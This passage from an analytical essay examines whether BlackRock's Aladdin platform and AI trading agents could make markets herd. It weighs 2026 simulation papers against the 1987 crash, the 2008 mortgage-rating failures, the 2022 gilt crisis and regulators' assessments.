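Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI in finance. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) combines three effects in one model. The first is herding. AI systems trained on similar data make similar mistakes, which don't average out however many investors there are. The second is self-fulfilling prediction. If AI systems wrongly mark a company down and investors sell its bonds, the company has to pay more to borrow, which weakens it. The systems then learn from data that seem to confirm their prediction. The third is that people who rely on the systems lose the skill to judge for themselves.

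The model sums up the strength of the feedback as

r = (share of investors using AI × similarity of their signals × strength of self-fulfilment) ÷ price impact,

and extreme losses grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r), since each round of mispricing produces another round r times as large. The authors estimate adoption at 70%, similarity at 0.60 and self-fulfilment at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. Extreme losses are then 18% to 54% larger, so a loss of 10% would become one of between 11.8% and 15.4%.

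In the model, the trap exists only if signals are similar, and it makes extreme losses larger only if there is self-fulfilment. Loss of skill makes the trap hard to leave. Fund managers adopt AI partly because they can lose their jobs for being wrong alone, but removing that pressure later doesn't restore the old situation, because their own judgement has become a worse alternative. If relying on AI made the variance of a manager's own errors grow by 5% a year (an invented figure), it would be 63% higher after ten years. The model also produces a "calm before the storm", in which everyday volatility is lower than in a diverse market but extreme moves are larger.

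The evidence for these predictions is weaker than the theory. Data on 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 American investment managers show that large managers' portfolios became more alike after late 2016. Their average similarity rose from 0.089 to 0.100, on a scale where 1 means identical. Index investing and the growth of a few very large technology companies would also have made portfolios more alike. The 70% adoption figure comes from this convergence, so the convergence can't also be good evidence that AI caused it.

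The claim that risk accelerates as adoption spreads also has a problem. It depends on price impact falling, which the paper describes as a loss of market depth. But price impact is how far a given order moves the price, so when it falls the market is deeper. This makes the acceleration look doubtful but doesn't refute the broader idea of a feedback loop. The loss of skill seems the most useful part for thinking about Aladdin, because one could check it by asking whether client firms still employ people who can produce a risk estimate without the software.

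### Simulated advisers that sell together

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulates AI agents that manage money for individual clients. The agents trade 20 large American shares, with price histories built from real returns between 1990 and 2022. Each agent forms a view of the market using one of a few AI models, and a risk check runs every day. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve theirs after a 15% loss.

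Kohli calculates that the agents' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients the agents serve, because one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and different providers' models tend to agree. Spreading the clients evenly over a great many providers would raise the number only to 3.5.

In the simulation, the agents sell the whole market together because their risk checks respond to the same volatility at the same time. Their similar views don't have this effect, because an agent that dislikes one share mostly buys another. Kohli finds that when the agents hold 1% of the market, the five-day fall they cause exceeds 0.62% only 1% of the time. When they hold 15%, that threshold rises to 2.16%. Overall volatility hardly changes, so a regulator watching only that would miss the greater risk of large falls.

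Kohli then tried various remedies, with agents holding 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on the agents' extreme selling |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal AI providers | about 0% |
| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' daily trading in stressed markets | −35% |
| Different volatility targets, loss thresholds and memories | −52% |
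| The last three together | −63% |

The combined remedies had no measurable cost to clients. Kohli also replayed the returns of early 2020 with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined remedies. In a replay of the slower fall of 2008, they made the low point slightly shallower, because they sold early and had begun buying back before the bottom.

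The selling rules unsurprisingly cause the selling, since Kohli put them there. The failure of provider diversity is more interesting, but it is not evidence that having several competing risk systems would be useless. Adding providers changed the AI models that formed the views, but all the agents still estimated volatility with the same risk model, which is the part that corresponds to Aladdin. The simulation has other limits too. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, there are no bonds, and no investor deliberately steps in to buy from the agents.

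### A flaw that every agent shares

Kohli's simulation does show a benefit from having several providers when one of them makes an error. When the dominant provider's model was temporarily too pessimistic, the error lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider was one of ten equal providers.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general version of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their failures are independent, the expected loss is $10 million, and the total will exceed $18 million in fewer than one year in a hundred. If all the failures come from one flaw in a shared model, the expected loss is still $10 million, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Splitting the same money among 10,000 agents would make large losses even less likely if failures were independent,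 but it would not reduce the risk from a shared flaw.

The paper, written by Federal Reserve System staff in their own names, adds that agents can create a common risk without sharing a model. If each agent pays more attention to the others when markets are under stress, they will start to move together even if their models differ. All of the paper's numbers are illustrative. Its conclusion that only prevention can remove the worst risk assumes that no reviewer can intercept an irreversible action, which poorly describes a system where people place the orders.

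### What the models leave open about Aladdin

None of these models uses data on how Aladdin's clients behave. To apply the example of the 100 investors, one would need to know how much of the money on the platform is close to a limit, and what happens when a client breaches one. Suppose the platform covers $25 trillion, a tenth of it is right at its limits, and measured volatility doubles. The owners of that tenth would sell $1.25 trillion of investments if they followed the rule, but nothing if their risk committees granted waivers.

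There are some reasons to expect the lower end. Danielsson and colleagues class pension funds, the sort of institution that uses Aladdin, as passive investors outside the constrained group. A fund that hasn't borrowed can often keep its assets when prices fall. Clients' own adjustments to Aladdin's models may also help, since differences of roughly that kind cut extreme selling by about half in Kohli's simulation. But these research models can't show whether clients' settings differ enough, or whether clients would all tighten them in the same bad week.

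Separate settings would help less with a mistake in the parts of Aladdin that clients share. If its standard method underestimated the risk of one kind of mortgage bond, every client that relied on that method would unknowingly hold too much of the bond, even if it had set its own limits carefully.

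## What market crises and investment firms show

Investors have already used rules much like those in the models, and official inquiries have recorded what happened. The best-documented case is the stock market crash of October 1987, the year before Larry Fink founded BlackRock.

### October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a computerised strategy for limiting losses on shares. A model calculated how to split a portfolio between shares and cash at each level of the market, and the strategy moved money out of shares as prices fell. The bank in the earlier example did the same selling to cover its put option, but here investors did it for themselves. Most of them sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because that was cheaper than selling shares. Traders who profit from price gaps between futures and shares then bought the futures and sold the shares.

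The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Ronald Reagan appointed to investigate the crash, reported estimates that the strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. A typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. The market fell by about that much between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, after poor trade figures and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. By the weekend the models therefore wanted sales of at least

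0.20 × $60 billion = $12 billion,

but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned from its adviser that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders knew roughly how the models worked and could see that the insurers were behind, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and one institution also sold 13 batches of actual shares worth almost $100 million each. The Task Force notes that even these sales were a small fraction of what the formulas required.

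It took several interventions to stop the fall. On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve announced that it would supply the financial system with cash. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, describes officials telephoning the big New York banks to keep them lending to brokers. Citicorp's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with a normal $200 million to $400 million. Shares rose at the opening, then sank again as the insurers kept selling. Soon after noon the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in index futures, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. It lost almost 100 of them in the half hour after futures trading resumed. Many companies finally turned the market by promising to buy back their own shares, with the promised purchases totalling more than $6 billion by the evening.

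The suspension cut off most of the insurers, but it also removed the very low futures prices that had been scaring buyers away from shares. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of switching off the models.

Regulators disagreed about how much the strategy mattered. The CFTC (1988), the agency that oversees American futures markets, argued that the supposed spiral was at most a brief and limited adjustment that resulted from a general fall in share values and did not cause it. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* uses the agency's data to attribute 12% to 24% of sales in the main futures contract to portfolio insurance. The Task Force's figure for the Monday is over 40%. Much of the gap seems to arise because the Task Force left out trades by market makers, who buy and sell all day as a business. With those trades included, the $4 billion it attributed to portfolio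 insurance is about 20% of the $19.8 billion of futures sold.

Insurers clearly didn't cause the whole crash, since many other institutions were also selling. But a product that offered each investor protection made the market less stable, whereas step 3 of Curtis's argument requires the opposite. The crash better supports his warning about relying on the past. In ordinary trading, an investor could always find buyers near the latest price, and the insurers' strategy depended on this remaining true when they all sold at once.

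### The 2008 crisis

The credit-rating agencies' models failed worst in 2008. Banks had packaged thousands of home loans into securities and divided each package into layers, with the lower layers taking losses first. The agencies estimated how likely losses were to reach the top layer.

Suppose a package holds 1,000 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer is safe until 200 of them fail. If the defaults are independent, about 50 will fail and the chance of 200 is practically zero. Now suppose that in nine years out of ten only 2% of borrowers default, but that in the tenth house prices fall everywhere and 32% do. The average is still 5%:

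0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

The top layer now suffers losses one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but the agencies made a similar mistake by relying on records from decades when American house prices had rarely fallen nationwide. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. According to *BlackRock Inc*, banks had also designed many of these securities to get that rating, so the widely shared model had become a target to design for.

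BlackRock came out of the crisis well. The Economist credits its practice of analysing mortgages zip code by zip code. American officials hired it partly because it seemed to have fewer conflicts of interest than its rivals, and Greece and Britain gave it similar work. The magazine is too generous, though, in saying that much of the chaos would have been avoided if other firms had managed risk in the same way. In 2006 BlackRock and a partner paid $5.4 billion for Stuyvesant Town, a huge apartment complex in Manhattan, and in 2010 they defaulted and gave it up to their creditors.

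Of these episodes, this one best supports the film's warning, which the Kashiwagi story illustrates on a smaller scale. It is also the closest Aladdin has come to the role Curtis gives it, because the authorities used it while trying to preserve the existing financial system. But the rescue itself required decisions by officials and politicians, who could have chosen differently with the same valuations. The Federal Reserve initially lent AIG $85 billion, and Congress authorised $700 billion for a wider rescue.

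### British government bonds in 2022

British pension funds had spent years hedging against falling interest rates, which raise the present value of the pensions they owe. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, described how rules encouraged this in his 2014 speech *The age of asset management?*. A 1995 law required pension funds to hold assets worth at least 90% of their liabilities, and measured those liabilities using the yields on gilts (UK government bonds). Later rules made companies publish their pension deficits. Gilts tracked the liabilities better than shares did, so the funds bought gilts. Bank research suggested that their purchases between 1990 and 2010 lowered 20-year yields, after inflation, by about 1.65 percentage points. Lower yields then made the liabilities larger, which encouraged more buying.

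Many pension funds couldn't afford enough gilts to match everything they owed, so they used funds that borrowed. Suppose such a fund has £10 million of its clients' money, borrows £20 million and holds £30 million of gilts with a duration of 20 years. If yields rise by one percentage point, it loses about

20 × 0.01 × £30 million = £6 million.

It now has £4 million of its own behind £24 million of gilts, so its assets have gone from three times its own money to six times. To get back to three, it has to sell half its gilts or get another £4 million from the pension funds very quickly.

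On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts went from under 4% to about 5% in a few days. The Bank of England told Parliament that the rise over four days was more than twice the largest in its data, which went back to 2000. Funds across the market needed cash at the same time, and selling gilts to raise it pushed yields higher. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts. It had bought £19.3 billion by mid-October, which gave the funds time to collect money from their clients. By January it had resold all of these gilts.

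Most of the pension funds were becoming better off on paper even as this happened, because higher yields had cut the present value of the pensions they owed. The hedge had worked as designed, but lenders wanted cash that week and the saving on pensions would arrive over decades.

BlackRock was one of the main managers of these borrowing funds and presumably used Aladdin for them, since it runs its own portfolios on the software. That doesn't make Aladdin the cause, because the demands for cash came from the borrowing, whatever software a manager used. Legal & General and Insight, the other big managers, faced the same demands. As in 1987, widespread protection of individual portfolios made a fall worse, and if anything was preserving the world as it was, it was the central bank. The episode also supports the film's warning, because the funds had kept too little cash for a move that recent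 history gave them no reason to expect.

### Do Aladdin's users trade alike?

None of these episodes shows that people who use Aladdin behave alike. The Economist worried in 2013 that buyers, sellers and regulators might all make the same assumptions because they consulted the same system, and might then try to sell together in a panic. A portfolio manager who used Aladdin and often traded with BlackRock told the magazine that "nobody understands some of this stuff" without going through the company. The briefing also reported that it had become possible to engineer bonds to maximise the chance that BlackRock would buy them, which resembles what banks did with the rating agencies.

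Fink conceded that herding was possible in theory but insisted that it wasn't happening. "Our models teach you the kerbs of the road," he said, and they don't tell anyone how fast to drive. Jody Kochansky said in DPN's *BlackRock bets on Aladdin as genie of growth* that every client has a risk department that examines the model and adds its own views. Both answers are reasonable descriptions of normal days. But a risk limit is more like a kerb in Fink's comparison, and investors with different views will still all cut back when they reach the same limit.

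Fink also said that other systems, such as Bloomberg's, could reproduce most of what Aladdin does. That eases concern about BlackRock's power over its clients but not about herding, because similar systems could still prompt the same sales. A boss at a competing asset manager was more cheerful about firms sharing sources of information, remarking that his staff and the people they traded with all read The Economist.

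The magazine argued in its own editorial that the danger to the whole system would probably limit itself, since the more money followed BlackRock, the more others could earn by betting against it. There is some evidence that investors do avoid BlackRock, though it concerns the company's holdings and not its software. Writing for INSEAD Knowledge, Massimo Massa describes a study that he and two colleagues did of BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors. The deal suddenly increased BlackRock's holdings in some companies but not in others. Other institutions sold shares in which its stake had grown and bought comparable ones that the acquired funds had not owned. The affected shares fell in price and never fully recovered, and they became permanently harder to trade but also less volatile.

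Massa interprets this as fear that BlackRock might one day have to sell in a hurry. The finding shows investors avoiding a crowd before anything has gone wrong, as the editorial's argument implies. It can't show whether they would also buy during a panic, when betting against the crowd requires spare cash and strong nerves.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of Aladdin itself. In principle, a researcher who knew when many firms switched to the platform could test whether their trades became more like those of existing users, compared with similar firms that kept their old systems. Deutsche Bank's investment arm, for example, announced in November 2013 that it was moving to Aladdin. But the full list of clients isn't public. The researcher would also need daily trades, because quarterly holdings would miss a two-day rush to sell, and would have to allow for the possibility that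 firms choosing Aladdin were already alike.

### What regulators have concluded

In 2013 the Office of Financial Research, part of the American Treasury, warned that asset managers who sell consulting or pricing services to other asset managers create "interconnections and dependencies" that make the sellers more important to markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, considered placing the largest asset managers under special supervision, but in 2015 it put the idea aside to look first at the industry's activities.

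BlackRock replied to the board's next consultation on 21 September 2016, less than four weeks before Curtis released his film. In *Comments on Consultative Document for Proposed Policy Recommendations* (2016), the company argues that regulators should examine every supplier of such services, whoever owns it, before judging whether any of them creates a risk. It also says that investors in bond funds are too varied to react identically, and that it found no mass withdrawal from these funds in any quarter since 1988. The argument about suppliers is fair, but the one about bond funds is weaker because a quarter is a long time in a crisis, and the worst of the 1987 crash took two days.

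In the same letter, BlackRock opposes rules that would force funds to hold a minimum amount of cash. It argues that funds might have to sell into a falling market to stay above the minimum. BlackRock is right about that, but critics make the same argument about shared risk limits. The company evidently accepts that a common threshold set by a regulator can make investors sell together.

Haldane's 2014 speech gives several reasons why investors might move together, including accounting rules, the habit of judging managers against an index, and reliance on a small number of investment consultants. He does not mention Aladdin, and calls the evidence "far from conclusive". One of his findings counts against the hope that strong investors will steady a falling market. Among more than 2,000 British company pension funds between 2006 and 2012, the best-funded quarter, which had the most room to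 buy, roughly halved the proportion they held in shares as the crisis hit, while the worst-funded quarter kept their shares or bought more.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has been more concerned about a breakdown. Finadium's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report from early 2020, quotes the regulator's warning that the failure of a system like Aladdin could cause "serious consumer harm" or even damage the integrity of the market. Unlike herding, a failure could affect clients who all held different views, because they might be unable to see what they owned or send orders. In May 2026, American regulators were still deciding how to treat large firms that are not banks, and BlackRock (2026) again urged them to remember that an asset manager invests on behalf of others.

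Regulators now make the argument about common models more directly when they discuss AI. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board listed dependence on a few suppliers and more closely correlated markets among the main weaknesses that AI could worsen. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using AI might take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress. Both bodies were describing possible effects, which they did not measure.

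The law may also miss risks that arise because many institutions rely on the same system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model to be a systemic risk mainly from the amount of computing used to train it. Smaller systems on which hundreds of institutions depend, such as Aladdin's traditional risk models, could escape that test.

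### Overriding the system, and answering for it

There seem to be no public figures on how often Aladdin's users overrule it, so the best evidence comes from other systems. By the Friday evening before the October 1987 crash, portfolio insurers had made less than a third of the sales their models called for. This may be weak evidence about human judgement, because some of them wanted to sell more but couldn't do it fast enough.

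Researchers have better records from other professions. In a 2006 review of studies of hospital software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. The clinicians may have been using their own judgement, or they may have stopped reading the warnings, like the investment manager who said that risk reports make you numb. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) could also check results in *Discretion in Hiring*, a study of 15 firms that had introduced a test for job applicants. They found that the managers who most often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner.

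A high rate of overrides doesn't prove that people are deciding well. Overrides may still be useful in a market because they make investors' mistakes less alike, but that does little to help clients whose manager makes the wrong decision.

The legal notice in BlackRock's *Get the Aladdin advantage* gives users "sole responsibility and liability" for decisions related to Aladdin's calculations. It also reserves BlackRock's right to change or withdraw any function without notice. Making users responsible fits the company's account of who decides, but they may no longer have the staff to find a mistake, a danger The Economist raised in 2013.

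In 2007, a coding error at the asset manager AXA Rosenberg disabled part of the risk controls in its investment model. An employee found the error in 2009, but senior staff concealed it, and clients did not hear of it until 2010. American regulators calculated that the error had cost clients $217 million. The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. It had built the model and managed the money, so there was little doubt about who was responsible. If the fault had been in rented software, clients would still have turned to the firm first.

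Some investment firms have since given AI a larger part in decisions. In 2024 Bridgewater, an American hedge fund manager, opened a fund of about $2 billion in which machine learning makes most of the decisions under human supervision. Man Group, a British firm, described a more limited arrangement in 2025. Its AI agents propose trading ideas, write the code and test it on past data, and a human committee decides which ideas the firm will trade. But agents can produce proposals much faster than a committee can study them, and a committee that approves whatever did well on past data would add very little judgment of its own.
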